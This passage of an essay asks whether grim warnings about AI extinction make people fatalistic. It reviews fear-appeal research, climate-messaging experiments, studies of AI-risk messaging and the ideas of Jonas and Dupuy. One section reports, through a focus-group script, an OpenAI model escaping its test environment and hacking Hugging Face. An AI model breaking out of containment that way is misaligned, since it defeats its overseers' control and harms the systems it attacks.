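The better alternative may be to tackle the same danger in a different way. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and had made public communication and policy its top priority, though it continued to support some technical research.

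People who can't prevent a disaster may still be able to make it less severe. Some environmental writers think it is too late to avert the collapse of civilisation. Thaler argues that they are not fatalists, because they have a radical kind of hope. Preparation would do little against human extinction, but in a catastrophe that left survivors, an emergency plan might limit deaths to one billion instead of two billion.

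A person may also decide that a small chance of success isn't worth the hardship of pursuing it. A patient whose only treatment is gruelling and works one time in a thousand may prefer to spend her last months at home. She isn't a fatalist, because she accepts that the treatment could save her. A researcher who has spent years on alignment can make a similar choice about his own career. But a government that gave up on preventing an AI catastrophe would be choosing for everyone, whereas the patient chooses only for herself.

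## The argument that grim talk produces fatalism

Few people become fatalists by studying the Idle Argument. Someone might just hear, often enough, that AI will probably kill everyone, and stop trying. Ladish worried that Yudkowsky's slogan would have this effect, and people who share that worry make an argument with four premises:

1. Messages about severe dangers make people afraid.
2. People who are afraid and see no response that would work avoid the subject or lose hope.
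3. People who avoid the subject or lose hope do less about the danger.
4. When people do less about the danger, the disaster becomes more likely.

If all four premises are true, a speaker who frightens people without offering them a workable response may help cause the disaster. The second premise covers only people who see nothing useful to do, so the argument doesn't apply to every grim warning. Critics of "doom" often drop that condition and conclude that frightening people is always a mistake.

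### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The best-known account of how fear can stop people from acting is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. By then, many experiments had found that more frightening messages were more persuasive, but in others, frightening messages had failed or backfired. Witte wrote in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* that existing theories could explain the successes but not the failures.

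In Witte's model, a listener makes two judgments. She first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she stops there and does nothing. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US health officials said 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

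If the threat seems serious, the listener then judges efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is her belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is her belief that she can carry it out. A man at risk of skin cancer might doubt that sunscreen prevents it, or he might trust sunscreen but expect to forget to put it on.

The listener then weighs efficacy against threat. If she thinks she can cope, she tries to control the danger, for instance by buying sunscreen. If the threat seems too much for her, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by putting the subject out of her mind, deciding that the message exaggerates, or getting angry with whoever wrote it. Witte calls the point where threat starts to outweigh efficacy the critical point. For someone moderately confident that she can cope, a message can become more persuasive as it gets more frightening, until it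 passes the critical point and fails.

Witte turned this comparison into a score:

score = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

Here z is how many standard deviations a person's rating is above or below her group's average. A positive score predicts that she will control the danger, and a negative score predicts that she will control her fear.

Witte illustrates the score with two people who answer four questions about threat and four about efficacy, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Both are equally alarmed, with threat ratings that add up to 22. The first has little faith in the recommended response, so her efficacy ratings add up to only 7, while the second person's add up to 23. Witte subtracts the totals directly and gets −15 and +1, but her formula requires standardised ratings. Suppose the group's average total is 18 for threat, with a standard deviation of 4, and 17 for efficacy, with a standard deviation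 of 5:

| | Threat total | z(threat) | Efficacy total | z(efficacy) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First listener | 22 | +1.0 | 7 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Second listener | 22 | +1.0 | 23 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

The model predicts that the first listener will avoid the subject and the second will act. But the second listener is close to the critical point. A slightly scarier message that raised her threat total to 23 would lower her score to −0.05, and the model would then predict that she would avoid the subject too.

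Standardising the ratings compares people only with their own group, so roughly half of any group will get a negative score, however confident the group is. In a room of equally frightened people who all think an AI catastrophe is unstoppable, the slightly less hopeless half would score as if they were controlling the danger. The score can rank people within an audience, but it can't show whether the audience as a whole has given up. It can also be positive for someone who isn't worried at all, although the model predicts that she will do nothing.

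Witte's own tests, which she presented as pilots, gave the score weak support. Students read a message about AIDS and condoms, 40 in one study and 146 in the other. In both studies, students with positive scores had better opinions of condoms but were not clearly more likely to plan to use them. In the larger study, they had not clearly used condoms more six weeks later. If anything, students with positive scores were more inclined to call the message exaggerated, the opposite of what Witte had predicted.

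### What the fear-appeal studies found

A "fear appeal" is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people believe or do. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) combined the results of roughly 100 studies. Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than weak ones did, but the correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when they came with convincing advice about what to do, and produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject, when the advice was weak. That is good evidence for the second premise, at least for health risks.

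*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a larger analysis, covering 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. A typical person who had seen the more frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

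The evidence supported the first premise. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation. But researchers had designed those messages to be frightening, and a bare statement that someone's p(doom) is 10% might have much less effect. If Anders was right that people can't feel the loss of a hundred thousand lives, a message about eight billion deaths could leave some listeners calm.

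Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, and those without one still had an effect of 0.21. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05). That comparison used only 21 samples, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could have done some harm or some good. Still, most of this evidence counts against the claim that frightening people generally makes them give up.

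The results are less damaging to the second premise, because a message that leaves out efficacy may still reach people who already believe in a remedy. Witte notes that people who get no information about the response rely on what they already believe, and nearly every smoker already knows that quitting is good for the lungs. The figure of 0.21 therefore probably describes many people who already knew of a remedy, whereas the second premise is about people who think there isn't one.

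Some experiments in the analysis varied efficacy directly. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, the fear appeal had a large effect on the 278 people in the high-efficacy condition (0.81) but almost no effect, good or bad, on the 277 in the low-efficacy condition (−0.01). Smalec and Klingle's study of bulimia found a negative effect at low efficacy (−0.60), but with only 22 people, that could easily be chance.

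*Sixty years of fear appeal research* reviews six meta-analyses and argues against threatening health messages. It concludes that telling people how to cope, and especially convincing them that they can, promotes protective behaviour more than frightening them does. That fits the figures of 0.43 and 0.21 reasonably well. The two reviews disagree mainly about whether fear adds anything useful. The larger analysis is more persuasive on that point, because messages with no statement about efficacy still had some effect.

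Research on reactance, the resentment people feel when a message seems to push them around, also gives the third premise some support. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) found that angrier people tended to be less persuaded, with a correlation of −0.23 across 42 results. But the anger may not have been the cause, since people who already disagreed with a message had more reason to be annoyed by it. Messages about what people stood to lose also made them no angrier than messages about what they could gain, although only six results tested this.

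### Doom and the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because it threatens everyone and no individual can stop it. In *"Fear Won't Do It"*, an influential 2009 study of climate images, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked small groups of people in Britain how various pictures made them feel. The pictures that made climate change seem most important also tended to make people feel least able to do anything about it, while pictures of practical steps such as saving energy had the opposite effect. Unlike most fear-appeal research, the study measured feelings of helplessness, so it bears directly on the second premise. But it recorded only what people said they felt, not what they did afterwards.

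Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) studied denial. They suspected that grim messages would be hard to accept for people who believe that the world is just and that people mostly get what they deserve. In their first experiment, 97 American students read an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or ways of solving the problem. The grim ending made students with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical about global warming. In a second experiment, 45 people watched a grim video. Those whom the researchers had first prompted to think of the world as just became more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions. Both samples were very small. Because the hopeful article described solutions, its advantage may have come, as the four-premise argument would predict, from greater efficacy rather than a gentler tone.

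A much larger test gave a mixed result. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any of the others did, by 12.1% compared with a control group that read a passage of literature.

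The researchers also offered participants a more tedious task: searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page completed, the team paid for a real tree. Participants could do up to eight pages and completed 5.2 on average. People who had read the doom message completed fewer pages than the control group.

The message may have reduced tree planting by making participants feel hopeless, but other explanations fit at least as well. Writing a letter to a child of the future and reading an appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, and neither seems likely to cause despair. The exercises that reduced it were the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. However, some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took. Among several possible explanations,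 they suggest that thinking about such a huge problem may make planting a tree seem futile.

The doom message also lowered support for climate policies among people who began with low or moderate belief in climate change. Feinberg and Willer found a similar backlash in a far smaller sample. Yet the doom message made even sceptics more willing to share climate information, so it didn't simply drive them away from the subject.

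Another experiment is harder to fit into Witte's model. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change. The exercise that most increased people's intentions to act asked them to imagine living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It made them more afraid and angrier, but it didn't make them think their actions would have more impact. Information about carbon footprints raised people's estimates of their impact but not their intentions to act.

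This counts against the idea that people need a stronger belief that the response will work before fear can motivate them. But the exercise presented the bad future as preventable, which already implied that something could be done. The study also measured intentions rather than actions, and the tree-planting experiment showed that willingness to do something easy can differ greatly from willingness to do something hard.

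In January 2026, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reported that none of the messages it tested had increased Americans' donations to environmental causes. If well-known messages of many kinds fail to raise donations, a doom message's failure to do so is poor evidence that it caused despair. Most people probably don't change ingrained habits because of a few paragraphs.

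*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches to increasing public, political or financial advocacy among 31,324 US residents. The most consistently effective approach told people they can make a difference together and pointed to the emotional benefits of taking part. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This supports giving people a sense of efficacy, but it doesn't show that grim messages take it away.

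The climate research therefore leaves the third premise in doubt. Some people do less after a grim message, but nobody has shown that they do less because they have lost hope.

### Counting the people who give up

The fourth premise is true only when the abandoned effort would have reduced the danger. An arts reporter who stops reading about AI probably does not affect the danger, but an executive who cancels a useful safety programme may increase it.

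A warning can also discourage some people while recruiting others. Suppose 1,000 people hear a grim talk, and 50 of them already work on reducing AI risk. Ten of the 50 lose hope and quit, while 40 other listeners decide to start. The talk has produced ten fatalists, but 80 people now work on the problem instead of 50. An average effect such as 0.29 could miss losses like these because it measures only the overall change.

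The headcount could also be misleading. If the ten who quit were the most experienced researchers in the field, 40 beginners might not replace them for years. To establish that grim talk makes disaster more likely, a critic would have to show that it prevents more useful work than it inspires. None of the studies above measured that, and measuring it would be hard because the most important people in the audience may number only a few hundred.

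### Dangers that one person can hardly affect

A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of lung cancer whatever other smokers do, but almost nobody can protect herself from an AI catastrophe in that way. Suppose a million letters to politicians would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. On average, each letter would lower the writer's own chance of being killed by one in 100 million, which is hardly enough to justify writing it for her own sake. But it would do the same for eight billion other people, so it would save 80 lives in expectation.

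Health campaigns mostly appeal to people's wish to protect themselves. A warning about AI has to rely much more on their concern for others and their trust that others will also act, and experiments on smoking provide little evidence about either. Only 13 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed concerned the environment or society. The average effect of fear appeals in those samples was also positive, at 0.24, but the estimate was imprecise.

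In the same analysis, fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off actions, such as getting vaccinated, as for repeated ones, such as exercising. A single frightening talk may therefore do more to get people to sign a petition against a dangerous AI project than to sustain years of research or political campaigning.

Witte placed nuclear accidents and DNA technology among the dangers that people find both very threatening and hard to do anything about. AI catastrophe would probably belong with them. Her model predicts that people facing such dangers will try to control their fear, and one of her examples is the "angry protests" of people who live next to a reactor. But a protest might get the reactor closed. When only a government or company can control a danger, getting angry at that institution may be one of the few useful things an ordinary person can do, yet Witte's classification,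 applied strictly, would count that person as avoiding the problem.

People who can't control a danger may still want to know who can. Witte cites a poll, taken after the Chernobyl disaster, in which residents near two French nuclear power stations were asked what information they wanted. Only 11% chose the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. Forlini's friend, the arts reporter, was asking much the same thing.

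The team behind the tree-planting experiment guaranteed a tree for each page, so participants knew exactly what their effort would produce, even if one tree would make little difference to the climate. Nobody can guarantee that a letter to a politician or a year of alignment research will make AI any safer, so people may give up more easily on AI than on trees. The experiment also tested people minutes after a short message, so it provides little evidence about someone who has read bleak forecasts every day for three years.

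Efficacy also varies a great deal between listeners. A minister who can fund inspections of AI laboratories and a shopkeeper who has never met a politician might find the same speech equally frightening. Witte's model predicts that the minister is more likely to act and the shopkeeper more likely to change the subject. Surveys and online experiments, including the recent experiments on AI messages, reach far more shopkeepers than ministers. If grim talk made the public more fatalistic but persuaded a few ministers to act, those studies would probably detect only the fatalism.

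## What experiments on AI messages have found

A frightening talk about AI may affect a listener in several ways. She may now put the chance of extinction at 20% instead of 5%, which is a change of belief. She may lie awake, which is worry. She may decide that AI laboratories should need a licence, which is policy support. She may tell a pollster that she would write to her representative, which is an intention, but she has acted only if she sends the letter.

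These five outcomes don't always go together. Most of the voters who told The Argument that AI would probably wipe out humanity still left AI out of their top two issues. Yet people often cite an experiment that measured one outcome as if it had measured another. They take a jump in belief as proof that a talk mobilised its audience, or a low score for a message as proof that it makes people give up.

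### Belief

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His talk lasted 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same survey before and after. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%.

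That figure overstates how persuasive the evening was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median could only move in jumps. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order of size, so one person moving to the next range could in principle have shifted it by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

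| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. People who knew little about it moved most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. Ten self-described experts are too few to show whether experts tend to move the other way. There was also no comparison group, and some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour listening to the speaker.

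Survey participants had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A high answer therefore shows pessimism about what happens if nobody intervenes, but not necessarily fatalism. In the same survey, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People who had just concluded that nothing could be done would have had little reason to agree more strongly.

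For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI risk, and the fourth was a control group. All three articles explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One described only the dangers, one stressed promising work to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

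The fearful article raised the ratings most and the hopeful one least. Among people who read the fearful article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share choosing the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. But readers found it less credible than the other two articles, which weakened its effect. Witte's model predicts that some frightened people will decide a message is exaggerated. A simpler explanation is that an article containing only bad news sounds one-sided.

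### Worry

How much people worry about AI depends partly on how a writer describes the danger. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern about AI before and after reading a story about its risks. Every story increased concern, but stories about an individual victim increased it more than stories that gave statistics. Readers found the individual stories more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference.

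The result fits Anders's observation that people can mourn one death but not a hundred thousand. It also suggests why extinction is hard to write about, since none of its eight billion victims is an obvious one to focus on. A writer could describe a single family in a disaster that kills everyone. But the family's story would be equally moving whether the risk were 0.1% or 10%, so a vivid story can easily leave readers more worried than the evidence justifies.

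Another way to make people worry is to show them that something similar has already happened. The research firm Engagious tried this in the summer of 2026 in dial tests, where focus groups turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July they heard a script arguing that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

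For the August groups, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives neither scores nor the number of participants. The firm's new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the incident. Still, the incident probably made some difference, because an incident is better evidence than an executive's opinion, especially for listeners who suspect the executive of marketing.

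### Policy support

The people in the July dial tests supported six measures to regulate AI whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives were warmer towards these measures than towards "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. A campaigner who only wants the government to test AI models may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is likely.

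Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three of her articles raised support above the level in the control group. The hopeful article raised it most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. The study therefore doesn't show that hope is the way to win support for regulation, although people who summarise it tend to say so.

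Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective, and they found the article more credible. Its slight lead does not seem to have come from making them feel hopeful. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation. This is roughly what Witte's model predicts.

The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The fearful article raised support for a pause the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support one. They may have thought researchers were already making progress on the problem, and so seen less need to stop them. Campaigners therefore have to decide which policy they want before asking whether hope or fear works better.

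These results have several limitations, most of which Roniger acknowledges. She wrote the articles and used only one for each tone, so something other than tone might explain the differences. The hopeful article also contained information about solutions that the fearful one lacked. She tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also did not assign feelings at random, so people who already wanted regulation might have been more inclined to feel afraid.

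### Intention and action

Two other tests asked which messages would make people do something, and extinction came last in both.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

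This method shows which messages people prefer, but not how much the messages differ in effect or whether any of them would work. People might rank a message about jobs above one about extinction if the first would get 12% of them to sign a petition and the second 10%, but they might also do so if the figures were 2% and zero. Without a group that saw no message, the researchers could not tell these cases apart. A message that ranks last could still be worth sending, and one that people find uninspiring hasn't necessarily made them feel helpless.

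Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike any they have experienced. The test did not measure any of these. The first is also hard to reconcile with the other results, since messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too but did moderately well. The third fits better, because people have seen pictures of Hiroshima but have no comparable pictures of an AI takeover.

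Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to the lab's account in ZNetwork, *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, it tested 11 arguments about harms from AI and measured people's willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

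Jobs ranked differently in the two tests, partly because the American one did not include the environment. The American team's focus groups may also help explain the lower British score. Participants cared a great deal about losing their jobs but seldom saw this as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

The British trial also measured action, and by the end more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is impressive for a short online study, but the overall figure doesn't show which arguments led people to sign. If each person read one argument, only about 300 people read each of them. With groups that small and about a quarter signing, a researcher could reliably detect a difference between two arguments only if it was about ten percentage points or more.

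In the lab's results, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. Roniger found that fear was associated with support for a pause. Both findings could be right, because people can support a pause in a survey without acting on it. Anger usually has a target, such as a company or a council, which gives people someone to write to. But the association doesn't prove that making people angrier would make them act, since people who were already inclined to sign petitions may also anger more easily.

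The low scores for extinction may be due more to how little readers can do about it than to how grim it is. ZNetwork points out that every data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision, a water permit and officials willing to approve it. Opponents can therefore go to the next council meeting. In Seattle, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, and it then paused new data centres. The largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to London in February 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because an email takes much less effort than a march, but the people in Seattle also had a specific decision to influence.

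Messages about data centres and extinction therefore differ both in the danger they describe and in what readers can do about it. To separate these effects, a researcher could ask half the readers of an extinction message to do something specific, such as urge a named senator to vote for a named bill. If the message with this request did nearly as well as the one about data centres, the main problem would have been the lack of something specific for readers to do.

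### Who paid for the answers

Most of these tests come from people who want to change public opinion about AI. Soares, who spoke at Harvard and co-wrote the survey, leads an organisation that wants governments to halt dangerous AI development. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, say openly that they want to mobilise the public. Engagious wanted a persuasive case for safety rules. It also tested an optimistic script for the other side and reported that the script's arguments were weak, but people who write both scripts may write one better than the other.

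Social Change Lab also has an interest in its finding that environmental harm mobilises people most effectively, as does the Climate Emergency Fund. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund for such experiments, the lab said it wanted to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. It listed the fund among its recent funders. The fund has since directed more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the lab asks other funders to do the same in its article about the trial.

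These interests don't make the findings false. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their finding about extinction went against their own experience. The interests probably influenced the choice of questions more than the results. An organisation that wants to know which message will bring the most people out to protest has little reason to find out whether the losing message drove anyone to despair.

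### Fatalism, and the weeks afterwards

None of these tests measured fatalism. Roniger came closest by asking how effective people thought regulation would be, but someone who expects regulation to fail may still believe that a ban would work. In the August dial tests, some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" She doubted the proposed response, but she may not have thought catastrophe was inevitable.

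Researchers could measure fatalism by adding one question to the Harvard survey. People would estimate the risk if companies went ahead unimpeded, and then estimate it again on the assumption that governments cooperated to control AI as tightly as they could. The gap between the answers is the difference a person thinks action could make:

| | Risk if nobody intervenes | Risk with the strongest controls | Difference action could make |
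|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talk | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| After the talk, listener A | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| After the talk, listener B | 70% | 70% | None |

The talk made both listeners more pessimistic, but only B became a fatalist. A now has more reason to act. Kestin and Soares's question covers only the first column, so the two listeners' answers would have shown the same change.

A direct test of whether grim talk produces fatalism would need at least four groups. Two would read a frightening message and two a milder one, and one group in each pair would also learn about a response that could work. The researcher would count how many people took a real step, such as signing a petition, and compare the effect of learning about the response in the two pairs. If 10% of one group and 13% of another would sign, the experiment would need about 1,800 people per group to have an 80%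 chance of detecting the difference. That is about 7,200 people in total, roughly twice as many as in the British trial.

The researcher would also need to follow up with the participants. Roniger asked people whether they intended to look for more information about AI risks or start a conversation about them within six months. Those who had read the fearful or the hopeful article were somewhat more likely to say yes, but she had only a summer for the study, so she could not check whether they did. The petition in the British trial measured a real action, but only during the study.

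Research on animal advocacy shows why a follow-up matters. *The Effects Of Digital Advocacy* (Polanco, 2026) tested the short-term and long-term effects of online videos and articles about farmed animals. The videos and articles affected people emotionally but did not change their behaviour, and some backfired among people who usually sympathise with the cause. If only people's feelings afterwards had been measured, the videos and articles would have seemed successful. AI messages might do better, because signing a petition about AI is easier than changing what one eats.

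A follow-up could also show that an experiment had missed a benefit. A reader might do nothing on the day of the experiment, then join a campaign a month later after a friend raised the subject. She might also feel fine after one bleak article and hopeless after the fiftieth. A test with a single message can't detect either change.

### Before and after September 2026

All of these tests took place before Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the subject of extinction to a much larger audience. According to Fortune, senators had started to talk about extinction in public, which hardly any had done before. The magazine describes this as a shift in the "Overton window", the range of positions that people regard as politically safe at a given time.

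Some of the older results are probably more out of date than others. The Harvard talk changed newcomers' views much more than those of people who already knew the arguments, and there are fewer newcomers now, so a similar talk might change fewer minds today. The Hugging Face story may also have less effect now, since part of its effect in August came from surprise.

Extinction could since have moved up or down the ranking of themes. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that it did badly partly because people had nothing in their own experience to compare it with. If they were right, the Hugging Face incident and the public alarm of senior researchers should have helped. But people may also have grown tired of the subject, or come to see it as one party's cause.

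Even before September, the news affected what people said. During the British trial, there was a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the AI model from Musk's company. More participants wrote angrily about child safety in the week when the scandal was at its height. The American test ran about two months after widespread reports that a teenager had killed himself following conversations with ChatGPT, which may have helped the messages about children.

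The finding that a single victim worries readers more than a statistic should hold up better than the ranking, because researchers have found similar effects for many other topics. Testing the ranking would require showing the same 18 messages to a new sample. The wording should stay the same even where it now sounds dated, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a different result came from a change in public opinion or from the new wording.

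## The argument that avoiding disaster requires facing it

A grim article that discourages some of its readers may still be worth publishing, because people rarely prevent a disaster they have never heard of. The case for publishing it has three premises:

1. Preventing a disaster takes costly effort.
2. People make that effort only if they believe in the danger.
3. They believe in the danger only if someone describes it.

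If all three premises are true, nobody will prevent a disaster that nobody describes. But it doesn't follow that a description is enough, that it has to be frightening, or that everyone has to hear it. A hydrologist can warn the council with a dry memo and a flood map without alarming the rest of the town. The argument is also compatible with the claim that grim talk produces fatalism. A town won't build a flood wall if it hasn't heard about the danger or if it has been told that no wall could hold.

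The second and third premises have exceptions. A town might raise its riverbank to carry a new road and so stop a flood that nobody expected. People also learn about some dangers from smaller versions of them, such as cellars that get wet every spring. They may learn about severe AI risks from smaller accidents in the same way.

### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave this argument its most influential form in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, notes the book's influence on the German Greens. Jonas thought that technology had given people power over generations they would never meet, while their feelings still extended only to those around them. Nobody is automatically afraid for a child who will be born in 2200, the way they would be if they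 heard a bomber overhead.

Jonas therefore proposed that people have a duty to imagine the distant effects of their actions, and a second duty to let themselves fear what they imagine. He called this a "heuristics of fear", and Ferguson takes "heuristics" in its old sense of a way of discovering things. Jonas believed that people recognise evil more easily than good, and often learn what they value by imagining its loss. For example, a reader who pictures machines running the world and keeping humans fed and comfortable may discover that she cares about self-government as well as survival.

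Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes the rule Jonas drew from this, "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas proposed it because the stakes are enormous and forecasts about technology are poor. The rule concerns which forecast to act on, so a person can follow it without believing the gloomier one. Jonas also thought it unjust to mock people for raising an alarm about something that never happened. He wrote that "to have been wrong may be their merit", because their warning might have prevented it.

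Jonas's rule gives no weight to how likely the bad outcome is. Taken literally, his statement that nobody should ever gamble with the existence of humanity forbids anything with the slightest chance of causing extinction. Like treating extinction as an infinite loss, this gives no way to choose between two courses of action that might each cause it. Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, criticises assessments that look only at possible damage and treat every unrefuted hypothesis alike. He wants precautions to be provisional and in proportion to the threat.

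A milder version of the rule survives this objection. Jonas admitted that he was one-sided and, as Dinneen explains, defended himself with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the mistake one is more likely to make. If people tend to ignore distant dangers, they should give extra attention to bad forecasts. But by the same advice, an already terrified audience should give more weight to hope.

Ferguson also objects that a reasoned argument may be enough to make people care about future generations, without fear. Ferguson adds that Jonas didn't say whether children should share the fear, and gave little guidance on how to turn it into useful action before it becomes despair. The lack of guidance is a serious gap, because the fear-appeal studies suggest that people respond best when they know what to do.

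Jonas's politics worry readers most. He considered whether an ecological crisis might call for a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public. Dinneen reads these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing freely while they still can. Ferguson quotes a later remark by Jonas that fits this reading badly: "certain limitations on freedom are going to be essential if we're to survive." Jonas was less sure that deception would be needed. He also wrote that "the grim truth" might inspire people, which he called the better hope.

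### Dupuy's fixed future

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy admires Jonas but thinks the main obstacle to action is that people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom war with Germany had seemed both probable and impossible until it began in 1914. If Dupuy is right, reducing uncertainty through more research may do little to make people act.

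Dupuy finds a remedy in a parable by Günther Anders, which he retells in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, so he dresses in mourning. When people ask who has died, he says that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

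Dupuy calls this approach "enlightened doomsaying". The speaker asks people to imagine looking back on the catastrophe as a fixed event. But nobody can prevent a fixed event. If the ark saves the carpenter, his death was never part of the future, and Noah was mourning something that didn't happen.

Dupuy recognises this paradox and looks for a forecast that would still be true after people had reacted to it. His example is France's economic planners, who tried to describe a future so attractive and credible that people would bring it about. A credible forecast of catastrophe instead leads people to prevent what it describes. So he adds the words "barring an accident". The catastrophe keeps a small probability ε, and prevention works with probability 1 − ε. If ε were zero, he argues, the catastrophe would no longer be part of the future and could not frighten anyone into preventing it. This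 fits nuclear deterrence fairly well, since two governments certain that no war could start would have less reason to be careful.

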